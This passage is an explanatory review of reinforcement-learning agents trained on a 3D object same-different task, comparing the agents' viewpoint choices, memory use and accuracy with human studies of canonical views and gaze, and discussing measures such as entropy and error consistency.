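Solbach and Tsotsos credit the human data with improving the lesson plan. But with 6, 12 and 24 positions, the human-informed plan raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. Differences this small could easily come from chance or from which runs the researchers left out. With 12 positions, the number of looks fell by half, which is harder to dismiss. Only the human-informed plan produced a working agent with 48 positions.

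The result at 48 positions is the best evidence for the plan, but it does not show that the human data caused the improvement, because Solbach and Tsotsos compared only two orders. Many orders that begin with 90° might work, or many orders other than the naive one. Training agents on several randomly chosen orders would show whether the human-informed plan works better than most.

The human ranking behind the plan is also uncertain, because the two analyses of the trials gave conflicting results on whether orientation affects people's accuracy. If people don't find 90° easier, the new order may still help an agent, but for reasons unrelated to human vision.

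The paper's text and captions also disagree about which of two consecutive charts shows the results of the naive plan and which shows those of the human-informed plan. The captions are probably swapped, because they imply that the naive plan did better, while the abstract and the discussion both say that the human-informed plan did.

The paper does not link to the agents' training code, which could settle questions about the order of the lessons and the labels of the charts. Its appendix lists the main training settings, so another laboratory could attempt a replication. No replication or later version of the study seems to have appeared so far. The publication news on *The Lab Story*, the web page of the Laboratory for Active and Attentive Vision, the group behind these experiments, ends in 2025.

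### What "above human accuracy" means

Solbach and Tsotsos state that their agents surpassed average human accuracy with 6 and 12 positions. The agents reached 96.8% and 98.1%, compared with 93.8% for people. Plain PPO with 6 positions also surpassed the human average, at 94.1%.

These agents had far less to do than the participants, because each choice from the list immediately centered an object in the image. As the list grew, accuracy fell to 93.8% at 24 positions, 78.6% at 48 and chance level at 72. The researchers count 78.6% as a success, although it is only 57% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The agents scored 0% in the continuous room, which is the closest setting to what people faced.

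The agents also trained on the questions they had to answer. Each level has four objects, which gives four "same" pairs and 12 "different" ones, counting separately which object stands on which side. If the simulation used the same pairs and poses as the human experiment, three levels and three relative orientations give 144 possible trials, and 24 views of each give 3,456 different images. An agent that trains for millions of episodes could see each image many times, and it would learn from the reward after each trial whether its answer was right. Human participants saw each configuration at most once and received no feedback.

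The agents may therefore have learned what to answer for particular images without learning to compare objects in general. Solbach and Tsotsos cite a 2018 study of a related problem with flat images, in which Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre found that simple feedforward networks had trouble getting beyond rote memorisation in same-different tasks. Testing the trained agents on new block objects would help show whether they had learned to compare objects in general, but the paper reports no such test. The 98.1% result is evidence that an agent can master this particular set of objects when it has a short list of good views.

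The agents struggled most with lessons 9 and 10, and Solbach and Tsotsos note one striking similarity with people, whose accuracy also declines on these tasks. The agent first encounters the hard objects in lesson 9, and people were slightly less accurate on those objects.

The similarity is limited to the effect of object complexity at most, and in people the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. It does not extend to orientation, because people reportedly did best with hard objects at 90°, which appear in lesson 9 or 10 under both plans. A simpler explanation for the agents' difficulty is that lesson 9 introduced four objects they had never seen, and by lesson 11 they had practised on them. To separate complexity from novelty, the researchers could train some agents on the hard objects first and see whether the easy ones then caused difficulty.

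## Which viewpoints agents and people prefer

All the successfully trained agents viewed the objects from very few positions. Solbach and Tsotsos report that the best of the agents with 12 positions to choose from picked the same one in 44.5% of its decisions. It also kept requesting images it had already seen.

Agents in this set-up averaged 5.11 looks per trial, so 44.5% is about 2.3 looks from the favourite position. That position offers only two images, one centred on each object. Unless the best agent took noticeably fewer looks than average, it must sometimes have requested the same image twice, which added no information.

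The agent favoured positions from which it could see both objects at once. In the example Solbach and Tsotsos illustrate, the camera points at one object and the other appears in the same image, so the agent can compare them without remembering anything. They do not report how many of the agent's looks showed both objects. People could have used similar positions, but in Solbach and Tsotsos's human experiment they often fixated on the same object several times in a row.

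### How concentrated the agent's choices were

Entropy, a standard measure from information theory, summarises how widely an observer spreads its choices. If the observer chooses position i with probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An observer who always chooses the same position has an entropy of 0, and one who uses all 12 equally has an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.6. Suppose the agent divided the remaining 55.5% of its choices evenly among the other 11 positions, giving each about 5%. Then

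H = −0.445 log₂ 0.445 − 0.555 log₂ (0.555/11) ≈ 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9

Any other division of the 55.5% gives a lower entropy, so the agent's true entropy is at most 2.9 bits. It could be as low as 1.4 bits, if a second position was as popular as the first and a third made up the remaining 11%. An observer who used three positions equally often would have an entropy of 1.6 bits, and one who used seven equally often would have 2.8. Solbach and Tsotsos describe a small set of dominant viewpoints, so the agent's true entropy is probably well below the maximum.

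### What the comparison with people leaves out

Solbach and Tsotsos compare a heat map of this agent's choices with a heat map of human fixations grouped into the same 12 cells. They describe people as using a wide range of viewpoints, but their text doesn't include a human percentage to compare with the agent's 44.5%.

This grouping hides much of what people did. If 12 cells divide a 3-by-4-metre room evenly, each is about a metre square. A person standing a metre from an object can change their direction of view by up to 45° with a one-metre sidestep, enough to see a hidden block, perhaps without leaving the cell. Someone else may move 10 centimetres across a boundary and be counted as changing viewpoint. The map also leaves out head height and the order in which people looked from each place.

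In their earlier paper, Solbach and Tsotsos mention two behaviours that could disappear in this way, because both can happen within a square metre. People moved closer to see more detail, and they followed an ambiguous view with one that resolved the ambiguity.

These losses are unlikely to explain why the human map looks more spread out, because grouping nearby positions mostly hides variety. Two other features of the comparison could exaggerate the difference. The human map appears to combine trials from many participants, while the agent's map shows the choices of one trained network. If each participant favoured a different spot, the combined map would still look even. People also had to walk between good viewpoints and made fixations on the way, whereas the agent jumped directly from one to another.

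Individual participants walked around a lot, so the contrast is probably real. Calculating the entropy separately for each participant would show how large the contrast is.

### The views people judge best

People also prefer some views of objects over others. Palmer, Rosch and Chase introduced the term "canonical view" for these preferred views in 1981. They measured preferences for a set of familiar objects in several ways, as described in *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996). In separate experiments, people ranked 12 photographs of each object, described how much of each side they could see when they imagined it, and photographed it themselves. In all three, people favoured off-axis views, such as a three-quarter view that shows the front, one side and some of the top.

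Blanz and colleagues suspected that a fixed set of photographs might exclude the views people liked most, so they gave 64 people a device for turning computer models in any direction and asked them to choose views for a sales brochure. Blanz, Tarr and Bülthoff published a journal version of the study in 1999.

Most participants again chose off-axis views. For the cow, the cars and the chairs, they typically chose a view 35° to 42° to the left or right of frontal and 8° to 15° above the horizontal. A smaller group viewed the chairs from straight in front. People also turned the teapot so that the spout and handle were both visible, and they avoided viewing the airplane from exactly level with its wings, where the wings would look like lines. Vision scientists call such a view accidental, because a slight turn changes the image drastically.

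Geometry favours off-axis views. *A Survey of Viewpoint Selection Methods for Polygonal Models* (Bonaventura, Feixas and colleagues, 2018) reviews 22 formulas for scoring views. One of them, viewpoint entropy, applies the entropy formula to each face's share of the object's visible area in the image. For example, a cube scores 0 bits when seen face-on, because only one face is visible, and log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, when seen from a corner, where three faces appear at equal size.

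Geometry alone does not determine which views people prefer. Participants in the brochure experiment hardly ever viewed cars from below but often viewed aircraft that way, as people do in daily life. They did not agree on a best view of unfamiliar objects, but they avoided views that hid parts or reduced a surface to a line.

The views people preferred also depended on the instructions. In a second experiment, Blanz and colleagues showed 45 people the name of an object, asked them to imagine it and then had them turn a model to match what they had imagined. This time many chose straight front or side views, and the level view of the airplane became popular. Palmer, Rosch and Chase, by contrast, had found that people preferred the same views in both kinds of task. Blanz and colleagues suggest that a brochure picture should contain as much information as possible, while a mental image has to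 be simple enough to hold in mind.

### The views people recognise fastest

People may also recognise objects faster from views they like. In a fourth experiment, Palmer, Rosch and Chase asked people to name objects as fast as they could, and people named them faster the more canonical the view was. But liking and naming speed are separate measurements, and familiarity or context can change naming speed.

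Edelman and Bülthoff showed in 1992 that some views are easier to recognise even when people have seen all of them equally often. Participants watched unfamiliar objects rotate, then had to recognise them in still images. They responded more slowly and made more errors on some views, but the differences shrank in a second session. Cutzu and Edelman later found that, for complex objects shaped like bent paperclips, a view one person recognised accurately could be difficult for another. They suspected that people had memorised the same paperclip in different ways, for example as a star or as a Hebrew letter.

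*Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* (Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow, 2023) describes an experiment with everyday objects tipped forwards or backwards in steps of 60°. Participants read a word such as "chair", saw an object and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. They performed best with the upright frontal view and worst when the object was tipped by 120°. The experiment did not include three-quarter views, so it does not show that frontal views are the fastest of all.

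In a follow-up with 32 people, the researchers placed the objects in front of scenes. A plausible scene, such as a kitchen behind a cup, reduced the disadvantage of the awkward view. How much a good viewpoint helps therefore depends on what other information the observer has. The block objects in the same-different task provide no such information, because they have no names and belong in no particular place.

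### The views people seek while exploring

People show a different preference when they turn an object to learn its shape. Perrett and Harries let people examine rotating potatoes and tetrahedra, and told them a recognition test would follow. According to Blanz and colleagues, people looked longest at potatoes seen end-on or side-on, and at tetrahedra with one face pointing straight at them. These are called plan views because they resemble an architect's drawing of one side of a building. Bonaventura and colleagues report that Harman and colleagues found a similar preference when people explored unfamiliar objects in virtual reality.

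Perrett, Harries and Looker studied how people view the same object, a wooden model of a machine part, for different purposes. When asked for the most informative view, most people chose an off-axis one. When people studied it for a later test, they dwelt on plan views. The object's geometry cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both tasks.

A plan view shows one face without distortion but hides most of the others. This is a serious drawback in a brochure, which may have room for only one picture. Someone who can turn the object is able to see the hidden faces a moment later.

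Toddlers also favour particular views when they handle objects, without being asked to judge or remember anything. In *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026) analysed 3,664 images from forehead cameras worn by 90 children aged 12 to 38 months, who each sat holding one toy at a time. For each image, a coder rotated a computer model of the toy until it matched the image, which gave the angle between the toy's longest axis and the child's line of sight.

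In 37% of the images, the long axis was within 10° of perpendicular to the line of sight, so the toy appeared at nearly its full length. A toy turned at random would be in this range 17% of the time (sin 10°, which is higher than 10/90 because more directions in space lie near the perpendicular than near the line of sight). The children also tended to hold the long axis horizontally or vertically in their field of view.

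The children's most common views were rotations around the toy's long axis, so the toy kept its length and direction while different sides came into view. Pereira and colleagues suggest that a stable axis may help children combine views into a representation of the whole shape, but say this needs a direct experimental test.

Part of the preference may come from how children hold the toy. The long axis was nearly perpendicular in 40.2% of images when children held the toy with both hands, and in 31.8% when they used one. Earlier work by James and colleagues suggests that grip is not the main cause. They put objects inside transparent spheres, which made every view equally easy to hold, and the preferences became stronger. Pereira and colleagues studied only four toys, chosen for their simple shape and clear long axis, and their cameras recorded the direction of the head but not of the eyes.

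The order of the views may matter too. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) describes experiments in which newborn chicks saw a single rotating object. The chicks learned to recognise it from new angles, provided its appearance changed slowly and smoothly. A person who walks around an object or turns it by hand gets this kind of sequence, but the agents that chose from a list of positions did not.

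### Views chosen by other trained systems

Not all other trained systems concentrate on a few views as these agents do. In *Look Where You Can*, Bali, Guru and colleagues (2026) built SightCAD, a system that reconstructs engineering parts. It places each part in a simulated room, sometimes against a wall or in a corner, and can view it from up to 36 directions. A view selector picks one to five of these directions, and a vision-language model then writes a program that draws the part. Bali and colleagues trained the selector with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on how well the drawn part overlapped with the real one.

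When the selector could choose only one view, it usually took one from a middle height, which Bali and colleagues liken to the canonical views described by Palmer and colleagues. With two, it chose fairly close views of the same feature, which help to establish depth. With three or more, it began to combine a front view, a view from above and a three-quarter view, much like those in an engineer's technical drawing.

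Bali and colleagues compared this selector with a simple rule that always adds the view revealing the most new surface:

| Views allowed | Surface seen, learned selector | Surface seen, coverage rule | Overlap with real part, learned selector | Overlap with real part, coverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 47.4% | 55.9% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 81.1% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
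| 4 | 66.3% | 82.5% | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 55.4% |

The learned selector's views showed less of each part but led to better reconstructions. Some of this advantage came from the drawing model, which had trained alongside the selector. When all the selection methods used the same drawing model, the advantage shrank to between 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points.

Further tests suggest why square-on views helped. Many of these parts are flat outlines that the program extends to a certain depth. When Bali and colleagues removed the information from views facing the outline, the model predicted the outline's measurements less accurately. Removing the side-on views mainly made its depth predictions worse. A length is easiest to read from a view that does not foreshorten it, so a plan view can be more useful than one that shows more surface.

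The selector's shift from one canonical view to several plan views resembles the difference between people choosing a picture and people exploring an object. The parallel is limited because the selector receives small images of all the candidate views before it chooses, so its task is closer to ranking Palmer's photographs than to walking around an object. It was also first trained to imitate the coverage rule, which may partly explain its choice when it is allowed only one view.

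Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2019), in *Emergence of Exploratory Look-Around Behaviors through Active Observation Completion*, trained an agent that has to explore. It starts from a random view of an object, sees four views in all and must predict how the object looks from every other direction. The agent has a memory, and its reward depends on how accurate its predictions are. On kinds of object it had not seen in training, its average error was 23.6% lower than that of a system limited to one view, compared with 18.1% lower when the moves were chosen at random.

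Even this agent often used only two or three of the 25 moves available at each step, although its training explicitly encouraged variety. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect a difficulty with the training method. However, each move is relative to the current view, so an agent that repeats the same quarter turn still sees a new side each time. The agents in the same-different task chose a fixed position instead, and repeating that choice could at best switch the camera from one object to the other.

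### What distinguishes the agents' preference

Agents, adults and toddlers all favour some views, but agents may differ from people in how strongly they favour them. The best agent chose its favourite of 12 positions 5.3 times as often as it would have if it chose evenly. Toddlers held the long axis nearly perpendicular 2.2 times as often as expected by chance. SightCAD's most common view accounted for 8.7% of its choices, about three times the share expected if the selector used all 36 views equally.

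These ratios are rough because they depend on how finely the researchers divided the possible views. The toddlers' 37% also covers many images, while the agent's 44.5% covers two images for each pair of objects. The evidence suggests the agent's preference was unusually strong, but a proper comparison would require people and agents to do the same task with the same choices.

The canonical and plan views that people prefer describe which side of an object faces the observer. The agent instead prefers a place in the room, from which it sees different sides when the objects' poses change. This place helps the agent partly because of how the two objects line up from there, a factor absent from studies of people looking at one object.

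The clearest difference is that the agent's favourite position largely replaced exploration of the object. People who dwell on plan views return to them while also examining the rest of the object, and toddlers turn the toy while keeping its long axis steady. The agent only had to choose between "same" and "different" for twelve objects it had practised on, and a few images could provide enough information for that.

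One way to test this account is to rotate both objects together by an angle the agent has never encountered, keeping their positions and relative orientation the same. If the agent has learned to look for informative sides of the objects, it should move to where those sides are now visible. If it has only learned that one place usually works, it should keep going there, and its accuracy should fall when the view from that place no longer shows which of the two answers is right.

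## How reward, memory and available actions shape a strategy

The best agent's reliance on one position may stem less from the block objects than from how Solbach and Tsotsos built and trained it. An agent's strategy depends on what its reward makes worthwhile, whether it can carry information from one look to the next, and which actions its designers allow.

### The price of a look

With a reward of +1 or −1, an agent that answers correctly with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average. Each look before the answer multiplies this by the discount factor γ, which Solbach and Tsotsos set at 0.99. Ignoring the small penalties, the expected return after n looks is therefore about

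R ≈ (2p − 1)γⁿ

The formula uses the average number of looks, which slightly understates the return when trials vary in length. It also assumes that long trials are as accurate as short ones. The last row of the table shows what an agent would earn if it looked as often as people and was equally accurate:

| Observer | Accuracy | Looks | 2p − 1 | γⁿ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, 12 positions, human-informed plan | 98.1% | 5.11 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
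| Agents, 12 positions, naive plan | 97.9% | 10.62 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Agents, 6 positions, random order | 94.1% | 5.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Agents, 6 positions, naive plan | 95.9% | 22.21 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Trial of human length and accuracy | 93.8% | 92 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

By this formula, an agent that takes five looks from one place gets the same return as an equally accurate agent that takes five looks from all around the room. Agents can also trade accuracy against speed. Answering 97.6% of trials correctly after four looks, 98.1% after five or 98.6% after six gives almost exactly the same return. Many policies are therefore about equally good, and the reward alone does not determine which one an agent learns.

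Each extra look reduces the return by 1%. An agent that is already 98.1% accurate therefore benefits from another look only if it raises accuracy by at least about half a percentage point. The reduction is small for one look but compounds over many. An agent could match the return of 0.35 in the last row by answering after five looks with an accuracy of just 68%. The people in the experiment had no such incentive to hurry, since they were told to put accuracy ahead of speed.

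The discount cannot explain why the agents with six positions took 22 looks after training on the naive plan. They were more accurate than the agents trained in random order, but their return, which training was supposed to maximise, was lower (0.73 against 0.83). The number of looks must therefore also have depended on how training proceeded.

Other training settings make long trials hard to learn from. PPO updated the policy after every 1,024 steps, which is enough for about 170 answers at five looks per trial but only 11 at 92 looks. PPO also gives earlier actions less direct credit for an unexpectedly good or bad result. With the published settings, this credit shrinks by about 6% per step, so a look gets 74% as much credit as the answer if it came five steps earlier, and less than 0.5% if it came 92 steps earlier. The agent can partly make up for this once it has learned to predict its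 own rewards.

An agent that can only guess has an expected return of 0 whether it answers immediately or keeps looking at one of the objects forever, so it has no incentive to answer quickly, or at all. This may help explain why agents in the continuous room often gave no answer.

### Rewards for looking

One of Solbach's alternatives to the +1/−1 rule rewarded the agent for looking at an object. After 92.38 looks, the human average, this reward shrank step by step and eventually became negative. No agent learned that version of the task under any reward rule. Even if one had, we could have concluded little from trials of human length, because the reward was designed to encourage them.

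A less prescriptive method is to reward the agent for choosing informative views. Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, trained agents that control both a body and a camera. A separate network estimates from two successive images how the body moved, and the agent loses reward when the estimate is poor. This encourages the agent to choose views that show the effects of its own actions.

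*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes the active-inference framework of Karl Friston and colleagues, a general principle that favours actions partly for the information they are expected to provide. Under such a rule, an agent that remembered its first look at an unchanged image would gain nothing from a second.

### Acting on one image at a time

The agents in Solbach and Tsotsos's study probably had no memory, although the paper does not say so directly. Solbach and Tsotsos describe the agents' network as a simple CNN (a convolutional neural network, commonly used to process images) with two layers of 256 units. Their list of settings includes no recurrent component, which would carry information from one step to the next. They also write that reinforcement learning needs some form of memory to capture what people do in this task.

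A memoryless policy responds to identical images in the same way, even when the situations require different actions. Glennerster (2022), in *Understanding 3D vision as a policy network*, points out that one additional number could be enough to distinguish two such situations, for example a kitchen before and after the kettle boils.

A memoryless agent that looks at the left object and then the right one has to answer from the second image alone. It can compare the objects directly only in an image that shows both. Solbach and Tsotsos present the agent's preference for such views as a learned strategy, but this network may have had almost no other kind of solution available.

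In principle, a memoryless agent could also store information in its position by going to different places after seeing different objects. The background of the next image would then indicate which object it had seen. But this method would spread the agent's choices over many positions, whereas the best agent made 44.5% of its choices from a single position.

The agent's lack of memory would also explain its repeated looks. The program draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, and a memoryless policy assigns the same probabilities again if the image has not changed. If the agent has the same chance q of answering after every look, it takes 1/q looks on average, so a mean of 22 looks implies a chance of about 4.5% per look, and a mean of five implies about 20%. On this account, the agent keeps looking because the program has not yet drawn an answer, not because it is inspecting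 the objects more closely.

A memoryless agent can still benefit from delaying its answer, as the simplest version of the task in Solbach's dissertation shows. The agent had to say whether two shapes, each a square or a circle, were the same or different. It saw one at a time and could switch between them before answering. Suppose it answers "different" whenever it sees a circle, but when it sees a square it usually switches and only occasionally answers "same". It will always be right about two squares and always wrong about two circles. It will nearly always be right about a square and a circle, because it will usually see the circle before it answers. If all four combinations are equally common, its accuracy is close to 75%. No memoryless policy can do better, because any gain on two circles would bring a larger loss on the mixed pairs.

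However, Solbach's agents reached 95.3% in this version, even though the settings listed for their network include no recurrent component either. Either the images revealed the other shape, or the agents had access to earlier images in a way that isn't listed. The same could be true of the 2025 agents. In the grid versions, though, Solbach saw agents return several times to empty cells, and he thought this was because they didn't remember earlier visits. In one trial, an agent made six more moves after it had found both shapes. A lack of memory would explain much of the agents' behaviour, but it remains an inference.

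Records of the agents' choices could provide a quick check of whether they lack memory. A memoryless agent should be as likely to answer the tenth time it sees an image as the first. A stronger test would be to add recurrent memory, retrain the agents on the same lessons and compare them with the originals. If the lack of memory caused the repeated looks, most of those looks should disappear, and views of a single object should become useful.

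### Looks without walking

The list of positions also shaped the agents' strategy. Agents jumped directly from one position to another, and each look carried the same 1% penalty, whether the agent stayed where it was or crossed the room. People had to walk, and on average they moved their heads 18 centimetres and took about half a second per fixation. Someone walking around an object can look at it several times on the way, so some of the 92 fixations may have taken people almost no extra effort.

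Because aiming was automatic, an agent could select an object but not a part of it, and it received the whole image in equal detail. The agents therefore could not look back and forth between matching joints, as people did in the strategy that Solbach calls Alternating Fixation. They also had only a short list of positions to choose from, so they could not have shown the full variety of human viewpoints even if variety had helped them.

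The designers could restore some of these conditions one at a time. They could subtract a small amount of reward for every metre between successive positions, so that moving to a distant view would reduce the reward more than moving to a nearby one. They could also narrow the camera's field of view so that the two objects never appeared in the same image. A memoryless agent could then no longer make the direct comparison it seems to rely on.

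### People also avoid remembering

When looking is easy, people, like the agents, avoid relying on memory, although Solbach and Tsotsos treat memory use as a difference between the two.

In *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) studied people as they copied a pattern of coloured blocks that stayed in view. Each pattern had eight blocks in four colours, and participants moved matching blocks one at a time from a supply area to a workspace (described in detail in Pelz, 1995, *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*). Participants limited their use of short-term memory and looked again when they needed more information.

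Participants most often looked at the pattern, picked up a block, looked at the pattern again and put the block down. Pelz suggests they used the first look to get the colour and the second to get the position. Participants averaged 1.51 looks at the pattern per block, although in an earlier experiment people had copied up to four blocks from memory with few errors. They remembered some of what they saw, since the average fell from 2.0 looks for the first block to 1.2 for the last.

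People relied more on memory when looking became harder. Pelz increased the distance between the pattern and the workspace from about 15° to about 70° of visual angle, so participants had to turn their heads and bodies. Each look then took about 0.4 seconds longer, and the average fell from 1.43 looks per block to 1.17. In *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity* (Hardiess, Basten and Mallot, 2011), people had to walk between the areas. The further they had to walk, the more often they memorised large parts of the pattern instead of going back for each block.

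Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021), in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, measured this trade-off by having 24 people copy arrangements of eight objects in virtual reality. They counted how many features (an object's identity or its location) people used before looking back at the original. When looking back took the least effort, people used a single feature 60% of the time. The average rose from about one feature to about two when the original was 135° away from the workspace. Laboratory tests suggest that people can hold about four items in mind.

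Participants finished sooner when they relied more on memory, although the benefit levelled off at two to three features. Their usual way of working was therefore not the fastest. Remembering seems to take effort, since Draschkow and colleagues found that people looked at the model for longer when they went on to use more features. The agents' reward includes no penalty for remembering, so an agent with a recurrent memory could remember as much as its network allowed and might end up relying on memory more than people do.

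*Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* (Kumle, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 220 people who did the copying task and found that some consistently used more memory than others. Standard tests of memory capacity did not explain these differences. However, *Eye Movements as Proxy for Visual Working Memory Usage* (2023) found that people with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder, relied more on looking at the external world.

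When the angle between the two block objects was larger, people comparing them looked at one for longer before switching to the other. The same trade-off may explain this. Checking the other object took more effort, so they may have relied more on memory.

Seeing both objects at once reduced the agents' return by only 1%. An agent with an excellent memory might still choose that view, just as people look back at a pattern they could have memorised. A retraining experiment should therefore vary how much looking reduces the return, as well as the agent's memory. If agents with memory still prefer to see both objects at once, and change their behaviour only when doing so greatly reduces the return, a lack of memory was not the main reason for the original strategy.

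### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that reward can drive the abilities found in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception. Solbach disputes this in his dissertation.

Solbach also objects to the Markov property, the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. He argues that it does not suit a task in which people carry out long sequences of actions that depend on what they saw earlier. But the state can include everything the agent has seen so far, and Solbach himself explains in the dissertation that an agent in a partly observable problem can store earlier information in memory. The objection therefore applies to policies without memory, but not to reinforcement learning in general.

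Solbach's argument about the limits of trial and error is stronger. He points out that AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II, first learned from recordings equivalent to 200 years of play. The later experiments partly support him, because agents with 12 positions learned the task only when they had lessons. But the lessons changed the order of the trials, not the reward. By 2025, Solbach and Tsotsos had softened the claim, calling reward the fundamental signal but adding that efficient learning often requires other techniques.

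Solbach also objects that a child's brain is not a blank slate, because its structure matures while the child learns and may be largely a product of evolution. This is a good reason not to expect human performance from a small network with random starting weights and probably no memory. But it also makes the agents' failures weak evidence against the general claim that reward is enough.

Memory can help other active-vision agents. Shang and Ryoo tested theirs on simulated robot-arm tasks, with and without a recurrent memory that combined recent camera images. With memory, the score rose from 7.7 to 31.5 for stacking blocks and from 37.9 to 108.6 for fitting a nut, but only from 243.3 to 266.9 for opening a door. For stacking, though, an agent using a camera mounted on the robot's hand scored 73.0, more than any agent that controlled its own view.

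Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built FoAViS, a system that examines a still image through a series of fixations and stores what it finds in a map-like memory. As it learned to classify images and label their parts, the system began to avoid places it had just looked at, although its designers had not programmed it to. The same-different agents did the opposite. FoAViS differs from those agents in many other ways, so the contrast does not prove that memory made the difference. Memory is common in such systems, and 21 of the 23 earlier models that Hassler and colleagues compare can combine information from several looks.

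Pretrained agents can also control their own view of a 3D object. *3DHarnessBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on reconstructing an object by writing a program. In one setting, the model can move a virtual camera, zoom in on details and return to parts that are still unclear. An experimenter could give the same controls to a model comparing two block objects to see how an agent with extensive visual experience approaches Solbach and Tsotsos's task.

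Such an agent might succeed even in the continuous room, where every agent so far has failed, but it might not look at the objects as people do. If the reward depends only on the answer and the number of looks, training favours human-like exploration only when it makes the agent more accurate or lets it answer after fewer looks.

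## Measuring how far a strategy is from the human one

Which of two agents looks at objects more like a person depends on how researchers measure the resemblance. Solbach and Tsotsos compare their agents with people by the number of looks, two heat maps and the lessons that proved hard. These comparisons show a large difference, but not whether agents and people fail on the same pairs of objects or visit viewpoints in a similar order. Researchers have developed finer measures of shared errors and viewing order, mostly for people and programs looking at flat pictures.

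### Accuracy and effort by condition

Overall accuracy is the coarsest measure, since observers with equal scores can use different strategies. Splitting the trials by condition adds some information, because observers who compare objects in the same way should find the same conditions hard.

Human accuracy by condition is a weak test on the block task. The task has nine conditions, combining three levels of complexity with three relative orientations, and each has about 94 human trials. At 94% accuracy, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, as large as the difference between easy and hard objects.

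Effort is more informative, because every trial yields a response time and a number of fixations, whether or not the answer was right. Solbach and Tsotsos found that people made 58% more fixations on hard objects than on easy ones. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its number of looks, which would show the same increase if it rose from four on easy objects to just over six on hard ones. Solbach and Tsotsos report the agents' average looks only for each set-up as a whole, so readers cannot make this comparison from the published figures.

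Even a close match would leave the strategy open, because mental rotation and walking around an object both take longer at larger angles.

### Agreement on individual errors

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, which measures how much more two observers' errors overlap than their accuracies alone would predict. Both observers must judge the same stimuli. The researcher counts the trials on which both were right or both were wrong, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

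If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to compare raters, applied to this agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. A κ of 0 means the observers agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same trials.

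Suppose a person answers 94% of trials correctly and an agent 96%. By chance they would agree on 0.94 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.905, or 90.5% of trials. If they actually agree on 92%, κ is about 0.16. Almost all of their agreement is due to both observers usually being right.

The same example shows why κ is imprecise near perfect accuracy. In 100 trials, the person makes six errors and the agent four, so 92% agreement means that they both err on exactly one trial. With no shared errors, κ would be −0.05, and with two it would be 0.37. If their errors were unrelated, they would still share at least one about 22% of the time, so a κ of 0.16 from 100 such trials is hardly evidence that the errors are related.

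Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, studied this problem in simulations. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ spanned about 0.2, and estimates tended to be too low when accuracy was nearly perfect. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also interpret κ, for two equally accurate observers, as the proportion of trials on which one would have to copy the other's result, with the rest left to chance.

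The block task does not meet these recommendations. People completed only 18 trials each and were 93.8% accurate. If all participants were equally accurate, about a third of them would have made no mistakes. For such a participant, κ is 0 with any agent that makes at least one error, because there are no human errors for the agent to share.

Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. An agent that is right 98.1% of the time makes less than a third as many errors as people do. Even if each of its errors fell on a trial that a person also got wrong, κ could not exceed about 0.45. Researchers could make the measure more useful by shortening the viewing time until people were right on about three trials in four, then training agents to a similar accuracy.

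Geirhos and colleagues applied error consistency to people and 16 convolutional networks that classified pictures. In one test, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and every observer judged 1,280 of them. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The two networks therefore made errors much like each other's and unlike people's.

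Klein and colleagues later reanalysed a larger comparison of people with 52 networks. They confirmed that people agree more with each other than with networks. The differences between individual networks were mostly too small to rank them.

Two observers can have a high κ without sharing a strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that follow different steps but always produce the same list. They treat consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy, which is true only if the strategy causes the errors. Ana, the hypothetical observer who matches objects part by part and makes mistakes when her attention slips, would have a κ near 0 with an exact copy of herself, because their attention would slip at different moments. An agent's κ with people therefore means little without the κ between one person and another for comparison.

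### Where observers look

Gaze records can be compared even when observers make few errors, because a perfect trial still contains a series of looks. The simplest comparison ignores the order of the looks and measures whether two observers look at the same places. Comparing their entropy is not enough, because two observers can have the same entropy while favouring opposite corners of a room.

Researchers usually turn one observer's fixations into a map by blurring each fixation into a small hill, then check how high the map is where the other observer looked. Two common scores do this in different ways:

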